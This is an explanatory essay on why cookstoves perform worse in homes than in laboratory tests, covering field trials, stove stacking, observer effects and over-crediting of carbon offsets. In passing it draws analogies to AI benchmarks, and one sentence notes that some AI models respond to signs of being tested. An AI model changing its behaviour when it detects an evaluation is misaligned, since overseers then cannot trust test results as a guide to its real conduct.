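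None of these mistakes reproduced the worst results from Rwanda. Overfilled stoves emitted an average of 4.5 milligrams of PM2.5 per minute in the laboratory, compared with 8.7 in homes. The team changed one thing at a time, but a household may use poor kindling, overfill the stove and neglect to clean it in the same week. The team also ran only three tests for most conditions. The experiment shows that small changes in operation can lower a stove's rating by a tier, but it doesn't explain all of the smoke in homes.

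### Damp wood, large wood and a busy cook

Damp wood could make stoves smokier because drying it takes heat from the fire, but the evidence is mixed. At one of the Indian sites, Islam and colleagues found that traditional stoves emitted 35% more particles per kilogram when households used wood with more than 15% moisture. But fuel moisture and air humidity together explained only 23% of the variation between tests. Wathore and colleagues found no relationship between moisture and particle emissions in Malawi, where the wood contained 6 to 26% moisture.

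The Philips stove in Haryana offers a more direct test of whether damp fuel explains the difference. The wood in those homes was on average about as damp as the wet wood in the laboratory tests, yet the stove emitted 2.4 to 6.4 times as many particles per kilogram in the homes. Weltman and colleagues also hired a local cook to make ordinary meals with wet and dry fuel. She complained about the wet dung and changed how she managed the fire, and the team found no significant difference in emissions between the two. Damp fuel can make a fire smokier, but by itself it explains much less than a fourfold difference.

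The size of the wood may matter more. The laboratory tests in Roden's study used strips of Douglas fir about 1 by 2 centimetres across, while Honduran families used pieces about 5 centimetres thick. When the researchers gave some families oak cut to about 2 by 2 centimetres, average particle emissions fell by half, even though the oak was much damper than the families' own wood. The type of wood also changed, so the test cannot isolate the effect of size, but dampness clearly wasn't responsible for the original smoke.

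The same oak increased CO emissions by half, so the two pollutants moved in opposite directions. CO is easier to measure than particles, and researchers sometimes use it as a substitute. In Roden's laboratory tests it was a fairly good one, accounting for 59% of the variation in particle emissions. In homes, where fuel and operation vary, it accounted for only 9%, so a substitute that works in controlled tests can be almost useless there.

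Thin wood is easier to light and control, but somebody has to cut it and feed the fire more often. The forced-draft stoves in Malawi needed pieces about 1 by 5 centimetres. Households commonly used longer pieces that stuck out of the top, which let vapours escape without burning properly. Wathore and colleagues find the use of longer pieces unsurprising, because cutting branches to size is extra work.

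Laboratory technicians also watched the fire constantly and added fuel often, in small amounts, while cooks in Honduras had to prepare food, look after children and do other household jobs. The cooks' fires switched between flaming and smouldering about six times an hour, compared with 2.5 times in the laboratory, where many fires never smouldered. The laboratory fires were much steadier, but how often a fire switched did not reliably predict which household would produce the most smoke. Ahlberg (2012) reports that a later analysis by Bond's team similarly found that stoves in a Honduran village rarely ran under ideal conditions and that poor operation produced the highest emissions.

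### Tasks other than boiling water

Much household cooking needs only a low fire. In Haryana, the Philips stove burned about 7 grams of wood a minute, close to the 6 grams it burned while simmering in the laboratory and far below the 14 to 18 grams it burned while bringing water to the boil. Weltman and colleagues calculate that a laboratory test would match this fuel use if 89% of the wood were burned during simmering. That change would not remove the difference in smoke, because the stove emitted more than six times as many particles per kilogram of fuel in homes as it did while simmering in the laboratory.

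Boiling water is not a realistic test for some stoves. The angithi, a traditional Indian mud stove, holds slowly smouldering dung and simmers milk or animal feed for hours. When a local cook used it for animal feed, it emitted 32.3 grams of particles per kilogram of fuel, about 65 times the 0.5 grams measured in an earlier water boiling test. To boil water, the stove had to burn in a way its owners would normally avoid. The true difference may be greater, because the earlier test also counted particles larger than PM2.5.

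An unsuitable test can also make a stove look worse. Griddle stoves heat a flat metal plate for foods such as tortillas and are poor at boiling a pot of water. Johnson and colleagues note that, unlike most other types, these stoves have burned their fuel more completely in homes than in water boiling tests. They call this a potential exception and cite one earlier study, so the evidence is limited. It suggests that a stove can perform better in homes than in the laboratory if it is better suited to the household's cooking than to the test.

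### Stoves that leave less to the cook

Johnson and colleagues compared laboratory and home results using modified combustion efficiency, the share of the carbon emitted as CO₂ or CO that is fully burned to CO₂. Excluding charcoal, the average difference between laboratory and home was smaller for cleaner stoves and almost zero for gas. They attribute this to how the stoves work. A wood fire can burn badly because the wood is wet or someone leaves a log to smoulder, but few things can make a gas burner burn badly.

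The particle measurements for gas are less reassuring. Johnson's team asked gas users to boil water and not cook food, because smoke from food would have overwhelmed the tiny amount from the flame. The households were therefore doing almost the same task as a laboratory. Islam and colleagues measured gas stoves during normal cooking and found that only 12% of the tests met the Tier 5 limits. Food, incense and other fires contributed to some of the readings. When the researchers left out tests with frying or other obvious sources of smoke, particle emissions were still about 14 times those in a recent laboratory study.

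Although that ratio is high, the amounts are small. The following table compares them with the results from Malawi, in grams of PM2.5 per kilogram of fuel. The laboratory figures are calculated from the ratios in Wathore et al. and Islam et al. The rows come from separate studies, so comparisons within a row are more reliable than comparisons between rows.

| Stove | Laboratory | Homes | Ratio | Extra smoke |
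|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional fire, Malawi | 2.1 | 7.8 | 3.7 | 5.7 |
| Philips forced-draft stove, Malawi | 0.8 | 4.1 | 5 | 3.3 |
| Gas stove, India | 0.05 | 0.7 | 14 | 0.65 |

Cleaner stoves have higher ratios because their laboratory emissions are so low that a little extra smoke raises the ratio a lot. The amount of extra smoke, which matters more to the person breathing it, is much smaller for these stoves. The gas figure is uncertain because it comes from five tests and many of the cleanest samples contained too little material to weigh reliably.

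Pellets give a wood stove some of the advantages of gas because they are dry, uniform and need no cutting. In *Pellet-fed semi-gasifier stoves in Rwanda approach gas-stove like performance*, Champion and Grieshop (2019) measured 91 cooking sessions with the Mimi Moto pellet stove and with traditional wood and charcoal stoves. The pellet stove reduced most pollutants by more than 90% compared with the traditional stoves. They rated its performance in homes at Tier 4 for PM2.5 and Tier 5 for CO, but its average of 8.7 milligrams of PM2.5 a minute falls in Tier 3 by the limits that Johnson and colleagues quote. The dirtiest pellet fires were as bad as the cleanest traditional ones, and half of the smokiest tenth of pellet tests involved refuelling.

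Pellets don't burn cleanly in every stove. Johnson and colleagues tested an Indian forced-draft stove, the Eco Chulha, with both pellets and wood. Pellets halved its CO emissions per minute but left particle emissions about the same. Households also need a steady supply of affordable pellets. Grieshop told NC State, his university, that pellets in Rwanda cost about as much as charcoal. But he said manufacturers made them from sawdust, and he did not know how far production could expand.

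These results suggest that the gap between laboratory and home, at least when measured as the amount of extra smoke, grows with the user's freedom to run the stove badly. An open fire can burn almost any wood and be tended in almost any way, a pellet stove allows much less variation, and a gas burner leaves the user little to control beyond the height of the flame. A stove can look advanced and still leave room for misuse. The Philips has a fan that improves combustion, but the user can still load it with wood that is too long.

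By the same reasoning, an AI tool with a narrow task and a fixed form of input should keep more of its test performance than a general assistant, whose results depend on what people ask and how they check the answers. Any comparison would have to distinguish ratios from differences, as with smoke. If a model makes errors on 1% of benchmark tasks and 5% of real ones, its error rate is five times as high in real use, but its score is only four percentage points lower. Which figure matters more depends on how much harm each mistake does.

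## What happens when households decide how to use the stove?

A new stove can burn cleanly and still do little for a family that cooks most of its meals on the old fire. The extra smoke that researchers measured in kitchens came from new stoves in use. Families lose more of the benefit when they cook on something else, or when the new stove breaks and isn't repaired. Continuing to use the old stove alongside the new one is called stacking, and families often have good reason to do it. Someone making rice and beans needs to heat two pots at once, and many new stoves hold only one.

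### How little use of the old fire undoes the benefit

In *Quantitative Guidance for Stove Usage and Performance*, Michael Johnson and Ranyee Chiang (2015) estimate how much stacking matters. They use a box model of the kitchen and assume three hours of cooking a day. Their open fire emits 40 milligrams of PM2.5 a minute, and their cleanest stove, in Tier 4 of the 2012 scale, emits 1 milligram. If the total cooking time stays the same, the household's average emission rate is:

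average rate = (share of cooking on new stove × its rate) + (share on old fire × its rate)

A family that splits its cooking equally between the open fire and the new stove produces an average of 20.5 milligrams of smoke a minute. That is about half the original amount, and 98% of it comes from the fire. Making the new stove even cleaner would hardly help this family, but moving another half-hour of cooking off the fire would remove about a third of the remaining smoke.

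In the model, about 10 minutes of open-fire cooking a day raises kitchen PM2.5 above WHO's interim target of 35 micrograms per cubic metre, even with no smoke from any other stove. Five minutes is enough to exceed the stricter guideline of 10 micrograms.

A lower-tier stove can also reduce smoke more than a higher-tier one if the family uses it more. By the same formula, a Tier 2 stove used for every meal reduces smoke by 69%, while a Tier 4 stove used for half the cooking reduces it by 49%. A buyer who chose by tier would pick the wrong stove if cooks found the Tier 4 stove so awkward that they used it for only half their cooking.

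Johnson and Chiang used laboratory emission rates, which are too low for homes. They also assumed that all the smoke mixes into the room, although much of it escapes through windows and eaves. These errors work in opposite directions, so the limits in minutes are rough. The comparison between stoves is more reliable, because it depends mainly on how much dirtier the open fire is.

### A lottery in Orissa

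Hanna, Duflo and Greenstone (2016), in *Up in Smoke*, followed what families did with a new stove for up to four years. Gram Vikas, an Indian charity, had funding to help build stoves for 15,000 households in the state of Orissa. In 44 villages, it held public lotteries among about 2,600 households to decide who would get one first. A third received the offer at the start, another third about two years later and the rest at the end. Because the order was random, the researchers could compare the winners with similar families who were still waiting.

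The stove was made mostly of mud, with an enclosed fire, a chimney and places for two pots. In laboratory tests it had used less wood and produced less indoor smoke than a traditional stove. Each household paid 75 cents of the roughly $12.50 cost and supplied mud and labour. Gram Vikas trained families to use the stove and paid a promoter in each village to encourage good practice and report breakages.

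Even so, many of the stoves were in poor condition or not used properly. The offer raised the share of households with one of the stoves by 62 percentage points, but the share with one in good condition by only 36. Among people who had a stove in good condition, about 60% said they used it properly, which included cleaning it weekly and using both pot holes correctly. Smoke escapes through an uncovered hole, and a blocked chimney sends it back into the kitchen. Multiplying 36 by 60% suggests the offer led to properly used stoves in good condition in only about 22 of every 100 households.

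The researchers also asked how many of its roughly 14 weekly meals each family had cooked on any low-smoke stove in good condition. They measured CO in the cooks' breath to estimate how much smoke the cooks had inhaled. The table shows the difference between households that received the offer and those that did not.

| Year after stove construction | Extra meals a week on a good low-smoke stove | Change in CO in cooks' breath (parts per million) |
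|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | −0.53 |
| 2 | 3.6 | −0.17 |
| 3 | 1.8 | +0.07 |
| 4 | 4.0 | +0.10 |

The averages combine families who never used their stove with families who used it for nearly every meal. Use recovered in the fourth year because Gram Vikas repaired and rebuilt stoves while it was in the villages for the second round.

CO fell by 7.5% in the first year, but the result was statistically significant only at the 10% level, a weaker standard than the usual 5%. In later years the researchers could not distinguish the effect from zero. They attribute the weakening effect to breakages, poor cleaning and falling use, but use explains only part of the pattern. Families used the stoves as much in the second year as in the first, and most of all in the fourth, when CO did not fall. The later estimates are also too imprecise to rule out a reduction as large as the first year's. The trial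 is therefore stronger evidence that the benefit was small than that it disappeared.

Health did not improve either. The researchers examined lung function, coughs, birthweight, infant deaths and many other outcomes. Of 30 estimates, three were significant at the 10% level, about as many as chance would produce, and all three indicated worse health. Families burned as much wood per meal as before and made 2.4 more stove repairs a year. Yet 89% of owners said they would recommend the stove, and over half of those gave lower fuel use as a reason. Hanna and colleagues suspect the owners were being polite to visitors they associated with the programme.

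One weakness is that the trial used CO as a substitute for particles, which were too difficult to measure on thousands of people in remote villages. The researchers cite a close relationship between the two pollutants during water boiling tests, but CO was a poor guide to particles in Honduran homes. The trial could therefore have missed a fall in particles, although the health and fuel results show no sign of one.

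### Was the stove too cheap to be a fair test?

*Cookstoves & the shadow of the past*, a commentary by a household energy researcher, objects that the controversy over cookstoves rests largely on one trial, in one country, of a stove that was arguably not improved at all. People in the field already knew to try out a stove with the community before distributing it. On this view, the trial showed what happens when a programme skips that step.

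Hanna and colleagues accept that the stove was one of the cheaper improved stoves, but reply that most of those that programmes had distributed were of this kind, with more than 166 million in use. People in the study each consumed about $145 worth of goods a year, so they could not have afforded a stove costing $100 to $150.

An earlier trial in Guatemala, RESPIRE, had used a stove in that price range, and staff visited every week to check it and arrange repairs. CO exposure fell by about 60% among women and 50% among children. The reduction in doctor-diagnosed pneumonia, the trial's main outcome, was not statistically significant. A better stove with close supervision reduced smoke much more, but the health results were still mixed.

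Because families stacked stoves, using the new one alongside the old, a cleaner design would have helped much more only if people had also used it more. If a family moves a quarter of its cooking to a new stove, its smoke can fall by at most a quarter, even if the new stove emits nothing.

J-PAL describes two trials in which the stoves suited local cooking and people used them heavily. In Kenya, the new stove burned the same charcoal as the old one and required no change in cooking habits. Two months after buying it, 60% of households said they used nothing else, and charcoal use fell by 39%. In Senegal, 85% of households used a portable stove as their main one after a year, and fuel use fell by 30%. About half were still using it after three and a half years. These trials show that people will use a stove that suits them, but neither measured how much the stoves reduced smoke exposure.

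Both sides want long tests in real homes before any large-scale distribution. Hanna and colleagues called for them in a joint statement with the head of the Global Alliance for Clean Cookstoves, and the commentary quotes that statement with approval.

### Stoves sold at the market price

The families in Orissa may have neglected their stoves because they had paid almost nothing for them. In *The Effects of Fuel-Efficient Cookstoves on Fuel Use, Particulate Matter*, Beltramo, Blalock and colleagues studied people in rural Uganda who had paid full price for the Envirofit G3300, a factory-made metal stove that cost about $16. Buyers had a week's free trial and then paid in four instalments.

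The researchers followed 168 of these households and chose at random which would receive their stove about four weeks early. Comparing buyers who received the stove early with those who received it later gives the effect of owning one Envirofit. The final column of the table adjusts for changes in cooking during the researchers' visits.

| Change compared with open-fire cooking | Laboratory | Homes, as measured | Homes, after adjustment |
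|---|---|---|---|
| Wood | −50% | −12% | −1.7% |
| PM2.5 | −51% | −12% | −0.3% |

Even the unadjusted fall left kitchens with about 14 times as much PM2.5 as WHO's limit of 25 micrograms per cubic metre.

Stacking, or using new stoves alongside old ones, explains much of the difference between laboratory and home results. One Envirofit reduced the time open fires burned by about 30%. The researchers then gave every household a second Envirofit, to see if people were keeping the fire only because they needed to heat two pots. Open-fire use still fell by only 41% from its original level. Cooks made tea and sauces on the new stoves and kept the fire for slowly simmering beans and bananas. Total burning time across all stoves rose by about 20%, which offset some of the saving, though the extra burners were probably convenient for the cooks.

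After three and a half years, the team made unannounced visits and found 66 households cooking, only six of them with an Envirofit. Most of the stoves had not broken, and many showed signs of use, so durability was not the main problem. Yet 79% of households said they would buy the stove again, so, as in Orissa, people's opinion of the stove was a poor guide to how much they used it.

### Cooking while researchers are present

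The Ugandan measurements came from a three-day test in which technicians visited daily to weigh wood and ask what the family had cooked. *Using unobtrusive sensors to measure and minimize Hawthorne effects* (Simons, Beltramo and colleagues, 2017) examined whether these visits changed people's behaviour (an observer effect, or Hawthorne effect).

The researchers had already attached coin-sized temperature sensors to the stoves, with the families' knowledge and consent. The sensors kept recording after the technicians left. The team trained an algorithm on about 2,400 occasions when staff had noted whether a stove was lit, then used it to estimate cooking times from 1.7 million temperature readings.

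According to the team's working paper (Simons, Beltramo and colleagues, 2016), households used their two Envirofits for a combined 5.5 hours a day and their main open fire for 6.0 hours a day in the week before the visits. During the week of the visits, they used the Envirofits for about three hours a day more, and the fire for about 1.8 hours a day less, than in the weeks before and after.

Beltramo and colleagues used the same kind of comparison to adjust their results for a single Envirofit. Outside the measurement week, households used open fires for 2.6 more hours a day and the Envirofit for 2.4 fewer. The researchers assumed that an hour on the Envirofit burned half as much wood as an hour on the fire, as in the laboratory, so the change was equivalent to 2.6 − 1.2 = 1.4 extra hours of open-fire burning a day. Before the new stoves arrived, households had burned their fires for about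 14 hours a day in total. The extra burning therefore equals roughly a tenth of their earlier wood use and cancels most of the 12% saving.

That calculation is rough, as its authors say. It assumes that every hour on a given stove burns the same amount of wood, and that the laboratory saving holds in homes. The results for two Envirofits depend heavily on the method. Beltramo and colleagues estimate that, after adjustment, wood use fell by 2.5% and PM2.5 rose by 18%, while the working paper estimates that both rose by 4%. These figures also compare different months, so the weather may have affected them. The change in behaviour is well established for these households, but the exact size of the remaining saving is uncertain.

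The effect doesn't appear everywhere. The Clean Cooking Alliance's *Biomass Energy Initiative for Africa* (2025) compares sensor records from 25 households in South Africa and 24 in Uganda during and after intensive monitoring. It reports no discernible difference, and if anything people used the new stoves slightly less while researchers were visiting. The samples are small, and the brief gives no statistical test. The brief suggests that the result may depend on the stove, the available fuel and how independent the visitors seem. Researchers therefore can't apply the Ugandan correction to another project without checking for the effect there. This matters for carbon projects, many of which use the same three-day test to calculate savings.

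In Uganda the stove stayed the same and the cook changed, whereas some AI models can themselves respond to signs of a test.

### Pneumonia in Malawi

The Cooking and Pneumonia Study (CAPS) tested whether a much cleaner wood stove would protect young children from pneumonia. *A cleaner burning biomass-fuelled cookstove intervention to prevent pneumonia in children* (Mortimer, Ndamala and colleagues, 2016) reports on 10,750 children from 8,626 households in rural Malawi. The researchers divided the area into 150 village-based groups and randomly chose which would receive stoves. Each household in those groups received two Philips forced-draft stoves, a solar panel to charge the fans, training and free repairs. In laboratory tests, the stove produced about 90% less smoke than an open fire.

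Over two years, staff at local clinics diagnosed 15.76 cases of pneumonia per 100 child-years in the stove group and 15.58 in the comparison group. (A child-year is one child followed for one year.) The ratio was 1.01, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.91 to 1.13, so a reduction of more than about 9% is unlikely. The stoves did reduce minor burns by 42%.

Households were far from using the stoves for all their cooking. After three months, 73% said the stoves met all their cooking needs, but after two years only 50% did. In a sample of homes, sensors on one of the two stoves recorded an average of 0.51 cooking events a day in the first year and 0.34 in the second. If families used both stoves equally, the total was about one event a day in the first year and 0.7 in the second. This estimate is uncertain because fewer than half of the expected sensor records were usable. The fan batteries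 often failed, and the team repaired or replaced stoves more than 13,000 times, about three times per household.

Mortimer and colleagues also analyzed the results without the children whose families said they had never used the stoves. They excluded only 25 children for this reason, so the analysis could not show what would happen if families abandoned the open fire.

A follow-up study by Mortimer, Lesosky and colleagues (2020), *Pneumonia and Exposure to Household Air Pollution in Children*, examined whether the stoves had reduced the children's exposure. In the study, 1,805 children wore a CO monitor for 48 hours at a time. The typical level was 0.34 parts per million in the stove group and 0.37 in the comparison group, too small a difference to show a reliable effect. CO exposure was also unrelated to pneumonia. The researchers conclude that CO may be the wrong thing to measure in places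 like rural Malawi, and that future studies should measure young children's exposure to particles directly.

Without particle measurements, it is unclear which of two explanations accounts for the CAPS result. The children may have been breathing nearly as much smoke as before, because of stacking, breakdowns and the extra smoke these stoves produce in homes. About 40% of households also burned rubbish daily or almost daily, and children could breathe smoke from neighbours' fires. Alternatively, exposure may have fallen, but not far enough to prevent pneumonia. In Johnson and Chiang's model, halving a child's exposure reduces the risk of dying from a lower respiratory infection by only 12%, because the risk changes slowly when the air is very smoky. Cutting exposure by 75% reduces the risk by a third.

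### When families almost stop using the old fire

The four-country Household Air Pollution Intervention Network (HAPIN) trial removed most of these obstacles by giving families gas stoves and free fuel. Between May 2018 and February 2020, researchers randomly assigned 1,593 pregnant women to cook with gas and 1,607 to keep cooking with wood or similar fuels, according to *Cooking with liquefied petroleum gas or biomass and fetal growth outcomes*.

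Two papers with almost identical titles describe how closely families followed the plan. *Fidelity and Adherence to a Liquefied Petroleum Gas Stove and Fuel Intervention* covers pregnancy, when more than 96% of women in the gas group said they cooked only with gas. The other paper follows families until the baby's first birthday and also uses temperature sensors. The typical household used its old stove on 0.4% of monitored days. Gas refills usually took a day, and staff completed most repairs the day a family reported the problem.

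The women's exposure to PM2.5 fell substantially, but their babies were hardly any heavier. *Exposure–response relationships for personal exposure to fine particulate matter* reports average birthweights of 2,921 grams in the gas group and 2,898 grams in the comparison group. After adjustment, babies in the gas group were 19.5 grams heavier, with a confidence interval from 10 grams lighter to 49 grams heavier. Even a 49-gram gain would be less than 2% of a baby's weight. *Effects of a LPG stove and fuel intervention on adverse maternal outcomes* reports 47 cases of high blood pressure disorders in pregnancy in the gas group and 46 in the comparison group.

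Low use can't explain these results. The timing might, since women were typically about 18 weeks pregnant when their gas stove arrived and had already breathed smoke for much of the pregnancy. Or smoke may affect birthweight less than earlier studies implied. Many of those studies compared families who had chosen different fuels, and families with cleaner fuel tend to be richer and may take better care of their health in other ways.

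The trial shows that a large fall in exposure to smoke does not guarantee a visible improvement in a particular health outcome. It does not show that smoke is harmless, because it followed only young women and their babies for 18 months, while WHO attributes more than half of deaths from household smoke to heart disease and stroke.

The high level of use may also be hard to reproduce when families have to pay for gas. *Long-term effects of cooking with liquefied petroleum gas or biomass*, a study of children in Peru, warns that the cost of gas and continued use of wood can limit its benefits.

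### The chain from test result to health

A stove that performs well in the laboratory improves health only if it also burns cleanly in the home, the family uses it for most of its cooking, people breathe much less smoke, and the reduction is large enough to prevent disease. The studies measure different parts of this chain.

| Link | Studies that measure it | Main gap in the evidence |
|---|---|---|
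| Laboratory result to emissions in use | Wathore and colleagues; Roden and colleagues | Instruments and visitors may change the cooking |
| Share of cooking on the new stove | Hanna and colleagues (surveys); Beltramo and colleagues, Simons and colleagues, CAPS and HAPIN (sensors) | A sensor detects heat, not whether the cook is using the stove well |
| Stove use to smoke exposure | Hanna and colleagues and CAPS (CO); HAPIN (particles) | CO can be a poor substitute for particles |
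| Lower exposure to health | HAPIN | Short follow-up and few of the diseases that smoke may cause |

The Ugandan trial measured particles in the kitchen air, an intermediate measure between the stove's emissions and what a person breathes. The Orissa trial and CAPS also compared the health of families with and without the new stove. Health ministries care most about whether the stove improves health, but a finding of no improvement doesn't show which link failed. HAPIN is more informative because the researchers measured use, exposure and health in the same trial and found that use and exposure had changed as intended.

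An AI benchmark score also doesn't measure how often people use the tool. Suppose an assistant drafts good replies to 90% of customer enquiries in a test, but staff use it for only a quarter of their enquiries. It can then supply good drafts for at most 22.5% of the work. Raising the test score to 95% would add little more than one percentage point, while doubling use would add 22.5 points. Companies can measure use more easily than stove researchers can, because their software can record each use without a technician or a sensor. But a log entry, like a warm stove, shows only that someone used the tool. Companies need a separate measurement to find out whether the customer's problem was solved.

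## What happened when carbon credits were paid on estimated stove performance?

Carbon markets allow companies to sell credits based on estimates of a stove's performance. The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) describes a voluntary carbon credit as a tradeable instrument in its 2024 order *In the Matter of CQC Impact Investors LLC*. One credit typically represents a metric ton of carbon dioxide kept out of the atmosphere or removed from it. An airline can buy credits from a stove project to offset emissions from its flights. If the stoves saved less wood than the project reported, some of those emissions are not offset.

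The project developer distributes the stoves and collects the data, a verifier checks the data, and a crediting programme issues the credits. In *Pervasive over-crediting from cookstove offset methodologies* (2024), Gill-Wiehl, Kammen and Haya point out that developers hire their own verifiers and earn more when the estimates are higher. Stove projects had received about 79 million credits on the voluntary market by May 2023.

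### The crediting formula

Nobody can weigh wood that a family did not burn, so the developer has to estimate it. In simplified form:

credits = stoves in use × fuel saved per stove × emissions per unit of fuel

The full rules also deduct for stacking and for leakage, which is emissions the project causes elsewhere. The last term covers only carbon dioxide from non-renewable wood. Where trees grow back as fast as people cut them, the new growth reabsorbs the carbon dioxide, so burning less wood earns no credit for it.

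The rules differ most in how they estimate fuel savings. Some developers weigh the fuel in a sample of homes over several days, and others use meters or sales records. Two sets of rules start from the efficiency of the stove in a water boiling test or similar assessment. One is AMS-II-G, from the UN's Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), and the other is a simplified method from Gold Standard, which certifies carbon projects. Both assume that the family needs the same amount of heat in the pot as before:

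fuel saved = old fuel use × (1 − efficiency of old fire ÷ efficiency of new stove)

Suppose a family burns 2.5 tonnes of wood a year on an open fire, and its new stove has a laboratory efficiency of 30%. The CDM's old default efficiency for a wood fire was 10%, so the estimated saving is two-thirds of the wood, or 1.67 tonnes a year. Each tonne of dry wood produces about 1.8 tonnes of carbon dioxide. If the developer counts 80% of the wood as non-renewable, the stove earns 1.67 × 1.8 × 0.8 = 2.4 credits a year.

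In 2022 a CDM panel recommended a default efficiency of 15% for the old fire. That change alone cuts the estimated saving to half the wood and the credits to 1.8. If only 30% of the wood is non-renewable, the credits fall to about 0.7, even though the stove and the cooking have not changed.

An error in the laboratory efficiency figure can also cause a proportionally larger error in the credits. With the 15% default, a stove that reaches 30% efficiency in the laboratory but only 20% in the kitchen saves a quarter of the wood instead of half. The developer should therefore receive half as many credits, although the stove's efficiency is only a third lower.

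### Over-crediting in 51 projects

Gill-Wiehl and her colleagues recalculated the credits of 51 projects in 25 countries. These projects accounted for 40% of all credits issued under the rules they studied. The researchers replaced the developers' figures with values from published research. Where the research gave a range, they repeated the calculation many times with different values from that range.

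The projects had received 26.7 million credits, but the researchers estimated that the stoves had reduced emissions by only about 2.9 million tonnes. The projects therefore received an estimated 9.2 times as many credits as they should have (95% confidence interval 7.0 to 11.5). The researchers did not measure fuel use in these projects, so the estimate depends on how closely the households resemble those in earlier studies. For this reason, they chose studies of very similar stove programmes.

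The table shows how much over-crediting came from each input when the researchers corrected that one alone.

| Input | Credits issued, as a multiple of the corrected number |
|---|---|
| Share of wood that is non-renewable | 1.7 |
| Wood needed to make charcoal | 1.5 |
| Fuel consumption before and after | 1.4 |
| Share of stoves in use | 1.4 |
| Share of meals cooked on the new stove | 1.4 |
| Stacking | 1.1 |
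| Extra cooking once a family has the new stove | 1.0 |
| Emissions per unit of fuel | 0.6 |

The last input gave projects too few credits. An early agreement barred the CDM from crediting reduced deforestation, so its rules assume that families would otherwise have burned a fossil fuel, which has lower emissions. Multiplying all the rows gives only about 4.6. The errors interact within each project, so the total cannot be divided exactly among them.

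The two largest errors concern forests and charcoal production, which no stove test measures. Laboratory efficiency, default values, and surveys of how much fuel families burned all affect the third row. The study may understate the effect of laboratory efficiency. Gill-Wiehl and colleagues note that stoves are less efficient in homes than in laboratories, but they list no separate correction for this. For wood stoves under AMS-II-G, which uses the laboratory figure directly, errors in fuel consumption inflated credits 2.4 times, less than the 2.7 times caused by errors in the non-renewable share.

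The rules gave developers considerable freedom to choose favourable values, so a project could claim far too many credits without anyone falsifying a number. Better estimates of the non-renewable share had been available for eight years, but every project used higher values, on average three times as high. Projects that replaced charcoal assumed that making a tonne of it took at least 4.8 tonnes of wood, whereas the CDM panel later recommended a default of four. Some developers kept records of fuel purchases but did not use them in the calculation, which the rules also allowed.

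### Counting stoves in use

Projects reported that 86% of the stoves they had distributed were in use, and that families with a working stove cooked 98% of their meals on it. Independent studies typically found 58% and 52%. For every 100 stoves distributed:

- the projects' figures give 100 × 0.86 × 0.98 = 84 stoves' worth of full-time use;
- the independent figures give 100 × 0.58 × 0.52 = 30.

Together, these two inputs therefore inflate use by a factor of 2.8. They inflated the credits in the sample by less, a factor of about 1.4 each and about 2 combined. This is partly because some projects had weighed fuel in homes, and the researchers made smaller corrections to those results.

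The surveys help explain such high figures. Under AMS-II-G, a surveyor can ask only whether the household used the new stove in the past week or month. If so, the project receives credit as if the family had used it for all their cooking throughout the crediting period of one or two years, with a discount if they also report using the old stove. The surveyor works for the developer, and people often give the answer they think a visitor wants. Weighing fuel is more reliable, although the observer effect can still distort the result, as it did in Uganda.

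### Metering, and who would lose out

Over-crediting was lowest where developers measured fuel directly. The table compares four of the eight combinations of rules and fuel in the study.

| Rules and fuel | Main evidence for fuel savings | Over-crediting (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| AMS-II-G, wood | Laboratory efficiency and surveys | 23.5 (0 to 49.3) |
| Gold Standard simplified, wood | Laboratory efficiency and surveys | 19.8 (2.5 to 37.2) |
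| Gold Standard's main method, wood | Fuel weighed in sample homes | 8.9 (0 to 26.9) |
| Gold Standard metered, pellets | Meters or fuel sales for every home | 1.5 (0.6 to 2.4) |

The rules in the first two rows also rely on the weakest surveys, so their results can't be attributed to the laboratory test alone. The intervals are also wide. The metered result comes from only three pellet projects, none of which had received credits when the researchers selected them. The researchers also accepted the metered figures for stove use without correction. This is reasonable because meters avoid the bias of people giving answers to please a visitor, but the study did not check the meters against anything else.

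Gill-Wiehl and colleagues recommend prioritising metered projects and using carbon finance only for stoves that meet WHO's definition of clean. In *Excluding poorest is not the answer to over-crediting* (2024), four stove practitioners, including Roth and Masera, agree that many projects claim too many credits and that the rules need more cautious values. But they object to restricting credits to metered or clean fuels, because this would direct the money towards people who can already afford to buy fuel. A family that gathers firewood has no fuel purchases to record, and about 85% of rural households in Malawi rely on collected firewood.

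The objection is about who should receive carbon finance and does not affect the estimate of over-crediting. The original study answers part of it by allowing projects without meters to use conservative values from published research at no extra cost. But accurate accounting might leave little money for wood stoves. Based on the study's daily estimates, a pellet stove earns about 2.6 credits a year, while an improved wood stove earns between 0.07 and 0.4. At the low end, one stove would take more than ten years to earn a single credit.

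### A carbon-financed stove in India

A carefully run project can also fall short. *Carbon-financed cookstove fails to deliver hoped-for benefits in the field* (2016), from the University of Washington, describes a trial of the first stove programme in India to win approval for CDM finance. Ther Wint Aung and colleagues followed 187 families in Koppal District, Karnataka, and randomly chose about half to receive a single-pot wood stove. The local organisation dealt with problems promptly and lowered the stoves to suit the women using them.

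Laboratory studies had suggested that the stove could reduce wood use by up to 67%. In homes, the researchers found no statistically significant difference in fuel use between families with and without the stove. That does not rule out a small saving, but credits based on the laboratory figure would have paid for saving a great deal of wood that families were still burning.

Among the families who used the new stove, 40% also kept a traditional one, which they preferred for making roti. Using both stoves probably doesn't explain the whole shortfall in wood savings. If the other 60% had cut their wood use by 67%, average use among these families would have fallen by 40%, even if those who used both stoves saved none. Either the new stove saved much less wood in homes than in the laboratory, or families cooked more once they had it.

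The smoke results were slightly better. Indoor particle levels rose in all groups, probably because of the weather or festive cooking, but the typical rise was 51 micrograms per cubic metre in homes that used only the new stove, 92 in homes that used both the old and new stoves, and 139 in the comparison group. Families chose whether to keep the old stove, so other differences between the households may partly explain the gap between the first two figures.

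### The C-Quest case

C-Quest Capital, based in Washington, DC, was one of the world's largest developers of carbon credits. Its parent company made several admissions in the SEC's *In the Matter of CQC Impact Investors LLC* (2024), a settlement with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Former senior staff had manipulated data from 27 stove projects, and the company had received about six million credits that it should not have had, roughly 30% of its total. The company admitted three kinds of manipulation:

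- Staff altered survey data on fuel use, which made the savings look larger.
- In one project, staff altered an efficiency result. The stoves had to reach 25% to qualify and the company's own data showed that they had not, but it reported a figure just above the limit.
- Staff manipulated surveys to show that every stove was in operation. Training materials told surveyors to visit extra households to make up for those where the stove was missing or broken. Staff also checked in advance that households in the sample were using their stoves.

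The company made similar admissions to the CFTC, whose order adds that it had helped to create the crediting method for its stove projects.

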